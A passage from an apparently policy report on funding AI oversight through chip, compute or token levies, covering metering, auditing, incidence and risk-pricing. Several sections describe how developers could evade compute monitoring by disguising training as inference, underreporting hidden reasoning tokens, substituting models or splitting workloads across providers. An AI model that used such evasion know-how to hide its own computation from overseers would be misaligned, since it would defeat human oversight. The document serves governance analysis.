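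A better solution might be to put the meter inside the chip. *Hardware-Enabled Mechanisms for Verifying Responsible AI Development* (2025) describes chips that would count their own clock cycles, ideally in a sealed section that the operator could not alter. The chip could then sign its readings with a secret key to prove where they came from, a process known as attestation. Some chips already have sealed sections for protecting customers' data. But Kimpson and colleagues say the tamper-resistant monitoring needed to check computation does not exist yet. Even if manufacturers added it to new chips, data centres would still have millions of older chips without it.

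Governments could begin by keeping a register of chips. Sastry and colleagues suggested an international one in 2024, and other researchers are working on ways to confirm a chip's location remotely. To charge a levy on installed chips, an agency would need little more than their number, type and location. Rahman and Tajdari (2026) argue in *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* that registration and location are not enough unless a regulator also knows what the chips are doing, which is true for a rule against unauthorised training.

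### Telling AI from other work

If a levy exempted scientific computing or film rendering, someone would have to distinguish that work from AI. A computer can often do this from how a chip behaves, without access to the customer's code or data.

Rahman and Tajdari recorded nine readings, including power, temperature and memory use, once a second on nine types of Nvidia chip. The chips trained AI models, ran finished ones, mined cryptocurrency, and did scientific calculations and other work. Their program correctly identified whether a chip was training a model 98.2% of the time. It wrongly flagged about 3% of the other work as training. They also tried to disguise training in 20 general ways, and tested the program on each disguise without first showing it examples of that one. It caught most of them, but its accuracy on the hardest fell to between 43% and 87%.

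Gargiulo and Kulp used a probe around the power cables of a single H200 chip to distinguish between training, use of a finished model and non-AI work with 97% accuracy. When they disguised training as ordinary use of a model, the training ran between 28% and 69% more slowly. It isn't clear how well the method would work on a data centre with thousands of chips.

That loss of speed would discourage tax evasion. A training run that is 28% slower needs about 39% more chip-hours. At $2 per chip-hour, the 7.2 million chip-hours in the earlier example would cost $14.4 million, and the disguise would add about $5.6 million. If making AI look like scientific computing cost about as much, a developer would lose far more money than it saved by avoiding a $41,000 levy. But a developer hiding a banned training run might be willing to pay that much.

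False alarms could still make the tax expensive to administer. *Governing Through the Cloud* warns that even a 5% error rate might be too high when a provider has to report its customers to a regulator. A customer taxed by mistake could appeal, but the agency would have to pay people to hear the appeals. With such a low tax rate, it would probably be cheaper to tax all work on AI chips and refund universities.

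### Auditing tokens in three stages

Irwin and colleagues would have cloud providers help collect a token tax. The provider would first compare the developer's reported token count with its own logs. If that check failed, the developer would owe a standard amount based on average use of that type of model. Countries such as Norway have used similar standard rates to limit tax evasion. As a last resort, the developer would have to let outside auditors see how the model produced its answers.

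The researchers say the first two stages are unsolved problems, so for now a tax authority would have to rely on the third. Developers would resist it because the auditors could see trade secrets.

The first stage would also require cloud providers to collect information they don't have now. A provider can see that a developer's chips are busy, but the developer's own software counts the tokens. Irwin and colleagues would make providers record token use while protecting customers' privacy. A company that owns both the cloud and the model, as Google does, would have to audit itself.

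Developers also usually hide most of the reasoning that a model writes out before its answer. *Predictive Auditing of Hidden Tokens in LLM APIs via Reasoning Length Estimation* (2025) gives an example of a model using 2,624 reasoning tokens for a single request. The customer pays for these tokens without seeing them, and an auditor cannot count them from the answer alone.

Even visible text has no single correct token count. A tokeniser, the program that splits text into tokens, might treat "unbelievable" as one token or divide it into "un", "believ" and "able". If a model can produce the same text from different sequences of tokens, its developer could report the lowest count. A developer could also claim to be running one model while running another, which is known as model substitution. This would undermine the second stage, because the standard amount depends on the type of model.

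A standard amount would also be unfair unless models of the same type worked in similar ways. Suppose the standard is 1,000 tokens per request. A developer whose model uses 3,000 would pay a third of the tax due on its actual use, while one whose model uses 500 would pay double. Irwin and colleagues would apply the standard only when a developer reported suspiciously few tokens, but a dishonest developer could report just enough to avoid suspicion.

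Researchers have mainly studied the opposite kind of cheating, in which a developer charges customers for too many tokens. *The More It Says, the More You Pay* (2026) tested 15 commercial services and found behaviour consistent with overcharging in seven. Several groups have proposed ways for customers to check their bills. *CoIn* (2025), for example, would have developers commit to a record of their hidden tokens that an auditor could test without reading all of it. But *Token Inflation* (2026) found ways around CoIn and other checks and concluded that greater transparency cannot guarantee an accurate count while the developer controls the evidence.

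A tax authority has one advantage over these customers, which is that it could compare a developer's invoices with its tax return. A developer that overstates tokens on its bills would have to understate the same tokens to save tax, and business customers keep their invoices. Irwin and colleagues would tax a percentage of the price, which makes invoices even more useful. The hidden token count would matter most for free services and fixed monthly subscriptions, where no invoice lists tokens.

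### Downloaded models, resellers and split workloads

Invoices don't record usage when a company downloads an open-weight model and runs it on its own machines, because nobody sells tokens and no cloud provider sees the work. Irwin and colleagues suggest registering chips and monitoring them directly, but this would turn a token tax partly into a chip tax.

A chip-hour levy would cover downloaded models without special rules. If a company rented chips to run one, the cloud provider would count the hours, and a company that bought its own chips would owe the levy on those. A company running 50 chips all year would owe only about $2,500, so exempting small owners would lose little money.

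A levy could charge the same chip twice if a reseller rents it from a large provider and then rents it to someone else. Governments could avoid this by charging only the company that operates the chip. They would need to identify the final customer only if some customers were exempt. In 2024 the US Commerce Department proposed requiring American cloud providers and their foreign resellers to identify foreign customers, though for security reasons.

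An exemption could also encourage customers to split their work among providers. Suppose each provider ignored customers that used fewer than a million chip-hours a year. The developer in the earlier example could use 900,000 from each of eight providers and owe nothing. *Governing Through the Cloud* compares this to splitting up bank transfers to avoid reporting rules. The paper recommends common reporting standards so that providers can compare their records. It would be simpler to charge the levy from the first hour and let small users claim refunds, because they would have to declare their total use to get their money back.

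### Could tax and safety inspectors share the same meters?

An oversight agency would save money if it could use the same records to send bills and look for unreported training, but looking for unreported training requires more accurate records. In the earlier comparison, the world's AI chips ran for a hypothetical 87.6 billion hours a year. If the meters missed 1% of this, the agency would lose $5 million of its $500 million, which is an acceptable error for a tax. The same error would be unacceptable for safety inspections, because the missing 876 million hours would be enough for about 120 training runs of 10²⁵ FLOP.

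Safety inspectors might also need to distinguish training from ordinary use if an agreement restricted only training. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (2026) warns that this distinction may stop being reliable as models do more computing after training. A levy could avoid this problem by charging the same rate for both.

Detailed records would also reveal business secrets. Weekly chip-hours could show rivals when a developer had started training its next model and roughly how large it would be. Sastry and colleagues list leaks of commercial and strategic information among the dangers of monitoring compute. Customers already trust cloud providers with these records, but they might not trust an international agency with staff from many countries. The agency could reduce the risk by collecting only a total for each quarter and leaving the detailed logs with the company. Safety inspectors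 could look at the logs on site when they had a reason to.

A levy would also give companies a financial reason to underreport their computing, which would make the safety records less reliable. Developers avoiding safety rules would already have a reason to underreport. The financial incentive would be weak at a very low rate. A company running 10,000 chips all year would owe about $500,000 and could save $50,000 by hiding a tenth of them, which would hardly be worth the risk of a large fine. The incentive would be much stronger at a rate closer to the 35% that Bridgewater proposed.

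The agency could remove much of that temptation by assuming that every registered chip ran all year. A company that wanted a lower bill would have to prove that some of its chips had been idle, and inspectors could check this with electricity meters. Companies would then have a reason to keep good records. They could still save money by leaving chips off the register, so the agency would have to compare the register with customs records and manufacturers' sales records.

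## Who would bear the cost of a levy?

A company that pays a levy will try to recover the money, usually by charging its customers more. Chip makers would probably pay most of a small levy on AI chips out of their profits while chips are scarce, and pass more of it on to cloud providers, developers and users once supply caught up with demand. No published study appears to have measured who bears the cost of any AI tax. The closest evidence comes from national taxes on online marketplaces, where sellers and shoppers seem to have borne most of the cost.

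### How a market divides a levy

The division depends on how strongly buyers and sellers react to price. The elasticity of demand is the percentage by which purchases fall when the price rises by 1%, and the elasticity of supply is the percentage by which output grows. In a competitive market, a small levy raises the buyer's price by this share of the charge:

supply elasticity ÷ (supply elasticity + demand elasticity)

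A 1% charge on a $30,000 chip is $300. If the elasticities of supply and demand are both 1, the buyer pays $150 more and the chip maker keeps $150 less. This split doesn't depend on which of them sends the money to the government. If the law made buyers send it, they would offer less for each chip.

Nvidia is so dominant that a monopoly may be a better model. If demand is a straight line, so that the price is a − bQ when the company sells Q chips, and each chip costs c to make, the most profitable price is (a + c)/2. A fixed levy of t per chip raises the cost to c + t and the price to (a + c + t)/2, so the buyer bears half of the levy.

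A percentage levy works differently because it also takes a share of any price increase. If the chip costs $10,000 to make, a levy of 1% of the price would make the monopolist raise its price by only about $50. If the chip cost nothing to make, the price would not rise at all, since the price that earns the most revenue also leaves the most after a 1% levy. EconoFact's *The US – EU Dispute Over Digital Services Taxes* makes a similar argument about technology companies, whose cost of serving one more user is often tiny.

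| Market for the $30,000 chip | Buyer pays more | Maker keeps less per chip |
|---|---|---|
| Competitive, output cannot grow | $0 | $300 |
| Competitive, both elasticities are 1 | $150 | $150 |
| Competitive, supply elasticity 4, demand elasticity 1 | $240 | $60 |
| Competitive, output can grow at constant cost | $300 | $0 |
| Monopoly, fixed levy of $300 | $150 | $150 |
| Monopoly, levy of 1% of the price | $50 | $250 |

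A monopolist also loses profit on the chips it no longer sells. Langenmayr and Muddasani (2025) add in *Navigating the Amazon* that a monopolist's pass-through depends on the shape of the demand curve, so a pass-through of one half is only a reference point.

### From the chip maker to the user

Nvidia could easily afford a small levy. Its income tax expense was $11.8 billion in the quarter to July 2026. If its effective tax rate was no higher than the official American rate of 21%, its pre-tax profit was at least $56 billion, or 58% of revenue, though some of that may have come from investments. But high profits do not show who would bear a levy, which depends on whether Nvidia could raise its prices without losing sales.

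When factories cannot make more chips, a chip maker that already charges as much as buyers will pay for the available supply cannot raise its price without leaving chips unsold, so the levy comes out of its profit. But a chip maker might have kept its prices lower to please regular customers and let them wait for chips. It could then add the whole $300 levy to its price and still sell every chip.

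Shortages also end. Nvidia's data-centre sales in the quarter to July 2026 were more than double those of a year earlier, and although higher prices may explain some of the increase, output can clearly grow. As production becomes easier to expand, buyers would bear more of the levy.

An extra $150 on the price of a chip is a small cost for a cloud provider. A provider that rents the chip out for 80% of the hours in five years can recover the $150 by charging 0.4 cents more per hour, which is 0.2% of a $2 rental price. A levy on chip-hours would probably fall on cloud providers at first, because they already own the chips and would rather accept a lower profit than leave them idle. Later they might buy fewer chips, which would raise rental prices.

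Developers pay for computing when they train a model and again each time a customer uses it. According to *Tiered Super-Moore's Law* (2026), the cost of running a trained model depends on chips, memory and energy. A higher charge for these would raise the cost of every extra token, giving developers a reason to raise prices. They cannot recover what they have already spent on training, so a levy on training would at first come out of their profits. It could still discourage a company from training its next model.

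How much of a levy a developer passes on to customers also depends on its rivals. Several companies often run the same open-weight model and compete on price, so they would pass on almost all of a levy that applied to every one of them. Developers of closed models, which customers can use only through the developer or its partners, could absorb more of a levy. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis find in *The Emerging Market for Intelligence* that open models cost about 90% less than comparable closed ones, so some customers are willing to pay a large premium for closed models. If a levy applied only to the largest developers, competition from untaxed rivals would limit how much they could raise their prices.

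An earlier version of the same research, by Demirer, Fradkin and colleagues (2025), put the short-run price elasticity of demand just above one. This preliminary estimate includes customers who switch to another provider of the same model, so demand for AI as a whole probably responds less to price. *State of AI* (2026), which examined 100 trillion tokens of use on the model marketplace OpenRouter, describes overall demand as inelastic, with businesses paying high prices for important tasks and hobbyists looking for cheap models. *AI Token Futures Market* (2026) also predicts that independent developers and small teams will be the most sensitive to price, but offers no measurements.

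Developers could pass the levy on to some customers and not others, because customers cannot store or resell tokens. For example, a developer could recover the levy by raising the price for businesses that depend on its model and leave the price for hobbyists unchanged, and the businesses could not buy cheaper tokens from hobbyists instead.

Customers might not notice the levy. Demirer, Fradkin and Tadelis estimate that the price of a given level of AI performance has fallen roughly a thousandfold. A levy of less than 1% would slow this decline very slightly, so researchers would also find its effect hard to detect.

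A business user could face anywhere from none of the cost to all of it. If the chip maker, cloud provider and developer each passed on half of the cost they faced, $37.50 of the original $300 would reach the user. If each passed on everything, the user would face the whole $300 and might then recover it from its own customers.

People who have nothing to do with AI could end up paying part of a levy on electricity. Faivre and Cen report that the utility AEP Ohio told households to expect a $27 increase in their bills in June 2025, partly because of demand from data centres. Utilities can sometimes spread such costs across all their customers if regulators agree, so regulators would have to forbid this if they wanted data centres alone to bear the levy.

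### What happened when governments taxed Amazon's fees

Amazon raised many of its fees for British sellers by 2% in September 2020, the same as the rate of Britain's new digital services tax. It had announced a similar increase in France a year earlier, according to the Tax Foundation, an American think tank. In Canada it added a 3% surcharge from October 2024, and The Logic, a business news site, reports that Google also passed the tax on to Canadians. Peter Moon, who sells health supplements on Amazon, said the surcharge cost him enough each month to hire another employee. Canada cancelled the tax before collecting it, but sellers had already paid these surcharges for months.

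These announcements do not prove that the taxes caused the increases, because Amazon might have raised its fees anyway. To test this, Langenmayr and Muddasani studied what Amazon charged independent sellers to store, pack and deliver their goods between December 2017 and February 2022. They compared France, Italy, Spain and Britain, which introduced taxes of 2% or 3% during that period, with Germany, which did not. On average, fees rose by 0.5% for each percentage point of tax. Using a second method, they estimated the effect in each country separately and found full pass-through in France and Spain, more than full pass-through in Britain and no clear increase in Italy.

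To see what shoppers paid, the researchers then compared the prices of identical products sold by Amazon and by independent sellers, because Amazon owes the tax on the fees it charges those sellers but not on its own retail sales. After the tax began, independent sellers' prices rose by 0.8% to 2.6% relative to Amazon's. In France, Spain and Britain, the extra amount shoppers paid was 1.1 to 2.7 times the tax Amazon owed. In Italy, it was 0.2 to 1.1 times the tax. The researchers suggest that sellers rounded prices up or changed them for strategic reasons, and that Amazon may also have raised other fees.

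The study's results for books make it more likely that the tax caused the price increases. French and Spanish law restricts price changes on new books, and the study found no effect on book prices there. In Britain, where sellers can set book prices freely, books rose in price about as much as other products. The comparison is imperfect because Amazon could have changed its own prices when its competitors' costs rose.

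An earlier study, *Incidence of Platform Fees* (Tsai, 2021), examined two ordinary fee increases that affected only some products on Amazon. It found that shoppers bore a smaller share, about 45% of the fees charged to sellers, and sellers bore the rest. In both studies, much of the cost fell on people and businesses that did not owe the tax or set the fee. France's aviation authority likewise found that passengers bore most or all of the 2025 increase in the ticket tax.

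AI customers may have more choice than Amazon's sellers. Fradkin (2025) found that apps commonly use several models at once, although he thinks differences between the models give their developers some power over prices. Demirer and colleagues found that most firms still rely mainly on one model. Customers could not avoid a levy on every developer by switching models. Irwin and colleagues, who favour a token tax, say that economists still need to model how much of it consumers would pay.

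### The case against taxing an input

Many economists would object to a chip or compute levy, regardless of who bore its cost, because it would tax an input to production. In 1971 Peter Diamond and James Mirrlees showed that, under certain conditions, governments should tax final consumption and leave such inputs untaxed.

Suppose a drug company can test a molecule with $100 of computing or $105 of laboratory work. A 10% tax on computing raises the computing cost to $110, so the company chooses laboratory work. Society uses $5 more in resources to get the same result, and the government collects nothing. A tax on the finished drug would raise money without affecting how the company tested it.

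In *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea* (2026), the economist Brian Albrecht applies this result to AI. A tax would raise costs in drug research, weather forecasting and fraud detection, which all use computing. He adds that data centres are capital, and that taxing capital discourages investment that would make AI cheaper. He thinks computing may even deserve a subsidy, because companies learn from one another's progress, but he doubts that anyone could set the subsidy well. ITIF expects higher costs to slow adoption, especially by smaller firms.

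The Cato Institute (2026) warns that such a tax would "pyramid" as companies bought from one another. Suppose a software company sells a $100 service that uses $75 of tokens. The AI developer that sold the tokens paid $50 for computing, and the cloud provider paid $25 for chips. A 1% tax on each of these four sales would total $2.50, or 2.5% of the final price. A company that handled every stage itself would owe only $1, so the tax would favour large integrated companies such as Google over smaller rivals. According to the Tax Foundation, the French digital services tax has a similar problem because it covers many of the services that connect a seller to a buyer.

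Governments can avoid pyramiding by charging only once. A 1% levy on the $25 of chips would come to 25 cents, or 0.25% of the final price. Albrecht says a 10% tariff on car parts can become a 30% tax on the finished car, but a single charge on chips could not grow like that unless companies increased their percentage profit margins. The levy would still make computing more expensive relative to other inputs, as in the drug company's case.

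The Diamond–Mirrlees result assumes that markets are competitive, that governments can tax final products freely, and that no large pure profits go untaxed. AI chips do not fit these assumptions well. An international agency also could not impose its own sales tax, so it would have to compare a chip levy with the other funding it could get.

### Taxing final customers or excess profits

Korinek and Lockwood's *Public Finance in the Age of AI* (2026) sets out which AI taxes would do the least economic damage as machines replaced human labour. They expect consumption taxes to become the main source of revenue while people still consume most of what the economy produces. A token tax could count as a consumption tax if it applied only to final customers. They treat a compute tax as a tax on capital, and argue that governments should tax capital during this period only if consumption taxes cannot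 raise enough. Reason Foundation's *A ‘compute tax’ is the wrong answer* quotes their comparison of such a tax to "taxing steel during the industrial revolution".

Their advice changes if AI systems ever own most capital and use much of the output for their own purposes. A consumption tax would miss that output, so governments would have to tax AI capital directly. In a simple model, the best rate is 1 − β, where β is the weight people give to consumption a year from now compared with consumption today. If β is 0.96, the rate is 4%. A higher rate would give people more at first but slow the growth of the capital that supports them.

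Korinek and Lockwood would also tax *rents*, the profits above what a company needs to make an investment worthwhile. If a chip maker would invest for a 10% return but earns 20%, a tax on the excess should not change its decision to invest. Korinek and Lockwood say that if chip producers earn monopoly profits, taxing those profits is an efficient way to raise revenue. While chips are scarce, a small levy on them could have much the same effect, because it would come out of those profits.

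A more exact method is a cash-flow tax, which lets a company deduct its whole investment immediately. Suppose a chip maker invests $10 billion, receives $12 billion a year later and would have accepted $11 billion, a 10% return. With a 20% tax, the government pays the company $2 billion in the first year and collects $2.4 billion in the second. At 10%, the first payment would have grown to $2.2 billion, so the government gains $200 million, or 20% of the $1 billion excess.

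This would suit an oversight agency badly, because the agency would have to pay companies when they invested heavily, or rely on governments to do so. Excess profits are also hard to distinguish from fair rewards for risky bets. Nvidia spent years developing AI chips before demand took off, and companies might take fewer such risks if they expected to lose most of the gains to a tax.

Taxing only final customers would leave out the AI that businesses buy, but an oversight agency would have as much reason to test models used by businesses as models sold to the public. Korinek and Lockwood focus on raising revenue efficiently and leave aside taxes meant to reduce the risks of AI.

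### Does the objection matter at a very low rate?

In a competitive market, the economic loss from a small tax grows with the square of its rate. If supply can expand at constant cost, this loss is about ½ × demand elasticity × rate² × total sales. The table applies this formula to $430 billion of annual chip sales with a demand elasticity of 1. The revenue figures do not account for any fall in sales.

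| Rate | Revenue | Economic loss | Loss per dollar raised |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | $516 million | $0.3 million | 0.06 cents |
| 1% | $4.3 billion | $21.5 million | 0.5 cents |
| 10% | $43 billion | $2.2 billion | 5 cents |
| 35% | $151 billion | $26 billion | 17.5 cents |

By this measure, the objection hardly matters for a levy of 0.12% but is serious for a tax like Bridgewater's. Albrecht also cites Korinek's view that a compute tax would raise little money. That is a problem for funding a basic income, but less of one for funding an oversight agency, which does not need much.

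Monopoly makes a small levy more costly than the table suggests, because the company already sells too few chips. In the earlier example, a chip costs $10,000 to make and sells for $30,000, so each lost sale wastes at least $20,000 of value. A levy of 0.12% of the price would raise the price by about $6 and reduce sales by 0.03%. On $430 billion of sales, that means about 4,300 fewer chips sold and $86 million of value lost, or 17 cents for each dollar raised. A fixed charge of $36 per chip would raise the price three times as much and waste about 50 cents for each dollar raised.

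These losses would still be small, since $86 million is 0.02% of chip sales. They would disappear during a shortage if chip makers sold every chip regardless of the levy. Paying for an agency from national budgets would also cause losses, because general taxes discourage some useful activity. Still, the calculation gives governments a reason to prefer a percentage levy to a fixed charge per chip, although a percentage is harder to apply to companies that design chips for their own use.

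### Small companies and poorer countries

A revenue threshold can exempt small companies from a tax, but they can still bear its cost. The European taxes on Amazon applied only to groups with worldwide revenue of at least €750 million or £500 million. Most of Amazon's independent sellers were far too small to owe the tax, yet they paid higher fees. Similarly, a start-up exempt from a levy on computing could still pay more to rent chips from a large cloud provider.

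A refund would protect small companies more directly, but it would mainly help universities and other large users, because a small company might spend more on filling in the form than it got back. With a levy of 0.57 cents per chip-hour, a start-up that rented 10,000 chip-hours could claim back at most $57.

Irwin and colleagues would apply their token tax only to AI companies above a revenue threshold, to avoid holding back smaller ones. Governments would have to avoid a sudden jump in what a company owes at the threshold. With a $100 million threshold and a 0.37% rate, a company taxed on all its revenue would owe $370,000 as soon as it crossed the threshold, while one taxed only on revenue above the threshold would owe less than a cent on its first dollar over. Competition from smaller, untaxed companies would make it harder for large developers to pass the levy on to customers, so more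 of it would come out of the large developers' profits.

Users in poorer countries could bear part of an international levy even if their governments contributed nothing. A company in Nairobi that spent $10,000 a month on tokens would pay up to $37 more a month at a rate of 0.37%, or up to $300 more at the 3% Amodei suggested. Irwin and colleagues warn that higher prices could push out users who can barely afford AI. The tax they propose would be collected where customers use AI, so Kenya would receive the tax revenue from sales to Kenyan users. Revenue from an international levy would go to the agency instead.

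A fixed charge per token would be especially hard on these users because it would be a larger share of the price of cheap models. A levy set as a percentage of the price would take the same share from cheap and expensive models. Governments could also exempt the cheapest models, but powerful open-weight models are often cheap, and the agency would still need to test them.

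## Should a levy raise money or reduce risk?

A levy that funds an oversight agency works best with a low rate and a tax base that hardly shrinks in response. A levy meant to reduce risk needs a rate that matches the harm, and it succeeds only if companies do less of the activity it taxes. At the rates that would fund an agency, a levy on compute would probably delay AI development by a few hours. Any real reduction in risk would have to come from the agency's spending and the rules that governments enforced. No AI levy in force is known to target catastrophic risk, so the evidence comes from economic models and other fields.

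### Why the two aims conflict

Faivre and Cen give three reasons for taxing AI, and each implies a different base and rate. To correct harmful behaviour, governments should tax the harmful activity or the closest thing they can measure, as long as companies can still reduce what is taxed. The rate should equal the harm that one more unit does to other people. To redistribute gains, governments can tax profits, even if profits are a poor measure of harm. To pay for regulators, they can tax whatever creates work for inspectors, such as training frontier models, and the rate only has to cover the regulators' costs.

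Suppose governments charged developers $50 million for each frontier model they released without an independent safety test. If developers released ten untested models a year, the charge would raise $500 million. It would raise nothing if they had all ten tested to avoid it, even though the agency would then have ten models to test.

Tobacco taxes involve a milder version of this conflict. California raised its tobacco taxes after a 2016 ballot measure and spent part of the money on prevention education in schools. If fewer people smoke, the programme loses income but also has less smoking to prevent. An AI inspectorate's costs would not fall so closely in step with its income, because testing one dangerous model takes about as much work whether its developer trains two models a year or ten.

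A corrective levy on computation can also change behaviour in an unhelpful way, by giving developers a reason to find more efficient training methods. *AI Cap-and-Trade* (2026) argues for encouraging efficiency because it would make AI more accessible and sustainable. But a developer with a more efficient method could train a more capable, and possibly more dangerous, model for the same tax bill.

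### How much would a levy slow AI development?

Suppose developers do not change their spending on compute in response to a levy, and the amount of compute they can buy grows fivefold a year. A levy at rate t raises the price from 1 to 1 + t, so the same budget buys 1/(1 + t) as much. Developers reach the level they would have had without the levy once compute has grown by a factor of 1 + t. If this takes d years, then 5^d = 1 + t, which gives:

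d = ln(1 + t) ÷ ln(5)

At a rate of 10%, that is 0.0953 ÷ 1.609, or about 0.059 years. The table compares this result with two other ways of estimating the delay:

| Levy rate | Compute grows fivefold a year | Compute doubles every seven months | Gan's model of AI research |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.12% | 7 hours | 9 hours | 5 hours |
| 1% | 2 days | 3 days | 2 days |
| 10% | 22 days | 29 days | 16 days |
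| 35% | 68 days | 92 days | 52 days |
| 100% | 157 days | 213 days | 125 days |

The seven-month figure comes from the research group Epoch AI's estimate of growth in the world's AI computing capacity, cited in *The Economics of Recursive Self-Improvement* (2026). The last column gives the delay in capability, calculated with a formula from Gan's *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (2026), which models the period between the first AI that can automate machine-learning engineering and one that surpasses human scientists in every field. In Gan's scenario, this period lasts 18 months at full speed. Research speeds up with the square root of compute, so a developer with half as much compute for research would need 22.1 months.

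These are one-off delays. A 10% levy would make each level of compute arrive about three weeks late, but compute would keep growing as fast as before.

The delay also depends on how developers react to the higher price. If they increased their budgets enough to buy the same amount of compute, there would be no delay. If they bought 2% less compute for each 1% rise in price, the delay from a 10% levy would double to about 43 days. Chips are only part of the cost of computing. If they made up half of it, a 10% levy on chips would cause a delay of about 11 days. During a shortage, chip makers might pay the whole levy out of their profits, in which case developers would not slow down.

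Gan's scenario assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed, which is an illustrative figure, not an estimate. A month's delay at that speed lowers the cumulative hazard, which determines the probability of catastrophe, by 0.083. The 16-day delay from a 10% levy would therefore reduce the probability from 75% to about 74%. Even this small benefit depends on safety researchers learning something useful in the meantime. If they learned nothing, slower development would raise the risk by exposing people to dangerous systems for longer.

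The model also implies that a corrective levy might have to be very high. Each of its three competing developers considers only a third of the danger its research creates for the industry. If they considered all of it, they would cut research from 50% of their compute to 3.1%, and the probability of catastrophe would fall to 33%. A levy on developers with fixed research budgets would need a rate of roughly 1,500% to produce that cut. The developers would still be racing for commercial leadership, so a common limit on research could reduce the probability further, to 6%. Gan counts only the developers' own losses, and a levy that also covered the public's losses would have to be higher.

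### Why is catastrophic risk so hard to price?

Nobody knows how much expected harm each FLOP causes. Suppose a catastrophe would cost $100 trillion, roughly a year of world economic output. If a training run added a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophe, the right charge would be $100,000. At one in a million it would be $100 million, and at one in ten thousand it would be $10 billion. Regulators have no reliable way to choose among these figures.

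The risk also depends on much more than computation. *Training Compute Thresholds* (2024) argues that training compute is useful to regulators because it tracks a model's capabilities and can be measured before release, but adds that its link to capability and risk is already disputed and could weaken if developers find new training methods. *Risk thresholds for frontier AI* (2024) calls training compute "only a very imperfect proxy for risk". Two developers that used the same amount of training compute would owe the same levy even if one model had strong safeguards and the other had none. The first model to reach a new level of capability may also add far more risk than the tenth, although their developers would pay the same levy for the same compute.

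In *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (2026), Gan cites a finding by Guerreiro and colleagues that taxes are insufficient when developers' beliefs about risk differ. A developer that is sure its model is safe will see little danger even to itself, so slowing it down may take a much higher tax than slowing a cautious rival.

A higher price for compute could even make AI less safe. Jensen, Emery-Xu and Trager (2023), in *Industrial Policy for Advanced AI*, model a race in which developers buy compute and divide it between performance and safety:

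performance = B × (performance compute)^β

safety = A × (safety compute)^α × performance^(−θ)

Here A and B are constants, and α and β measure how quickly safety and performance improve with more compute. The exponent θ measures how much harder a system becomes to make safe as its performance improves. If the developers are identical, a higher price makes them safer only when θ is greater than α/β.

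Suppose safety and performance both grow with the square root of compute, so α/β is 1, and a levy makes developers halve their spending on each. If θ is 2, the odds that a developer avoids a disaster rise by 41%, because its system becomes less powerful and much easier to control. If θ is 0.5, the odds fall by 16%, because the loss of safety research outweighs the benefit of a less powerful system. Nobody has measured θ for frontier AI.

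Money cannot make up for some harms. Faivre and Cen argue that privacy loss and discrimination may be unsuitable for taxation in principle, because putting a price on them implies that some amount of either is acceptable. The objection is stronger for a catastrophe, since tax revenue could not compensate the people killed.

### Taxes, caps and tradable permits

Governments could limit compute directly instead of taxing it. Martin Weitzman's 1974 paper *Prices vs. Quantities* compares these two approaches. If regulators knew every cost and benefit, a tax and a cap could produce the same result. When they misjudge demand, a tax lets the quantity change and a cap lets the price change, so the better choice depends on whether the wrong quantity or the wrong price does more damage.

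Suppose regulators expect developers to use 100 units of compute under a tax of $10 per unit, and each extra unit is worth 10 cents less to developers than the one before. If every unit turns out to be worth $4 more than regulators thought, developers will use 140 units under the tax, but only 100 under a cap of 100 units.

| Harm to other people | Best amount | Loss with a $10 tax | Loss with a cap of 100 |
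|---|---|---|---|
| $10 from every unit | 140 units | $0 | $80 |
| $10 from the 100th unit, rising by $1 with each further unit | 104 units | $727 | $7 |

Weitzman's formula gives the average advantage of a tax over a cap as σ²(c − b)/(2c²), where σ² is the variance of the regulators' error, c is how fast the value of each additional unit of compute falls, and b is how fast the harm from each additional unit rises. A tax is better when c is larger than b. If AI becomes much more dangerous beyond some level of compute, b is large and a cap is safer. If the danger rises in proportion to compute, a tax is better because it lets developers use more compute when it is especially valuable.

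A cap on total compute would not alone prevent a very dangerous training run, because one developer could buy the whole allowance and spend it on a single enormous model. Governments would also need a limit for each run or a rule about the model itself. The AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* proposes domestic rules to moderate when developers build systems above a given capability level. According to Gan, the group's proposals include a monthly ceiling on risk and minimum shares of compute for customers and safety research. A ceiling on risk addresses the danger more directly than a ceiling on compute, but assessors would have to estimate the risk.

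In 2026, Joel Christoph, a fellow at Harvard Kennedy School, proposed tradable permits for compute in *What carbon markets can teach us about governing frontier AI*. A regulator would decide which training runs were high-stakes and cap the total compute those runs could use in each period. Developers would need permits to cover these runs, and could buy and sell the permits. Independent evaluators would assess each developer's safeguards, and a safer developer would need fewer permits for the same amount of compute. Random audits and rising penalties would discourage cheating.

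For example, a permit might cover 10²⁴ operations at the standard weighting, and an auction might set its price at $1 million. A run of 10²⁶ operations would normally need 100 permits. A developer with strong safeguards and a weighting of 0.8 would pay $80 million, while one with weak safeguards and a weighting of 1.5 would pay $150 million. The $70 million difference would give developers a reason to improve their safeguards, but also a reason to pressure the evaluators. If every developer had a weighting of 0.8, the cap would also be looser, because the same number of permits would allow 25% more computation.

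Christoph would use auction revenue to pay for auditors, evaluation and safety work in countries that lack them, and suggests that coalitions of countries could recognise one another's audits. This makes his plan one of the few that would both limit compute and fund oversight across borders. Emissions covered by the European carbon market, his main precedent, have fallen by about 47% since 2005, but governments issued too many permits at first and the price crashed. An agency funded by permit auctions would therefore need a minimum price or a large reserve. Christoph also acknowledges that "Compute is not harm" and that developers might split training runs to stay below the threshold.

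### Could one levy serve both aims?

The simplest way to combine the two aims is to raise money with a low levy and spend it on reducing risk. Gan notes that the economist Charles Jones has asked whether a tax on GPUs, the chips used for most AI work, should fund safety research. In one of Gan's calculations, moving compute from customers to safety research early in the 18-month period reduces the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%, compared with a one-point reduction from a 10% levy. Customers lose about 11.5% of the services they would otherwise have received during that period. But the calculation assumes that a regulator can redirect a large share of developers' compute, and a levy of 0.12% would pay for far less research.

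Governments could also charge lower rates for models that pass an independent evaluation. At the 0.37% rate from the earlier comparison, a developer with $65 billion in revenue would owe about $240 million a year, so halving its rate would save it $120 million. That is probably enough to persuade developers to seek the evaluation. But Faivre and Cen warn that companies can learn to pass a benchmark without reducing the underlying risk. And if every developer qualified for the halved rate, the agency would lose half its income.

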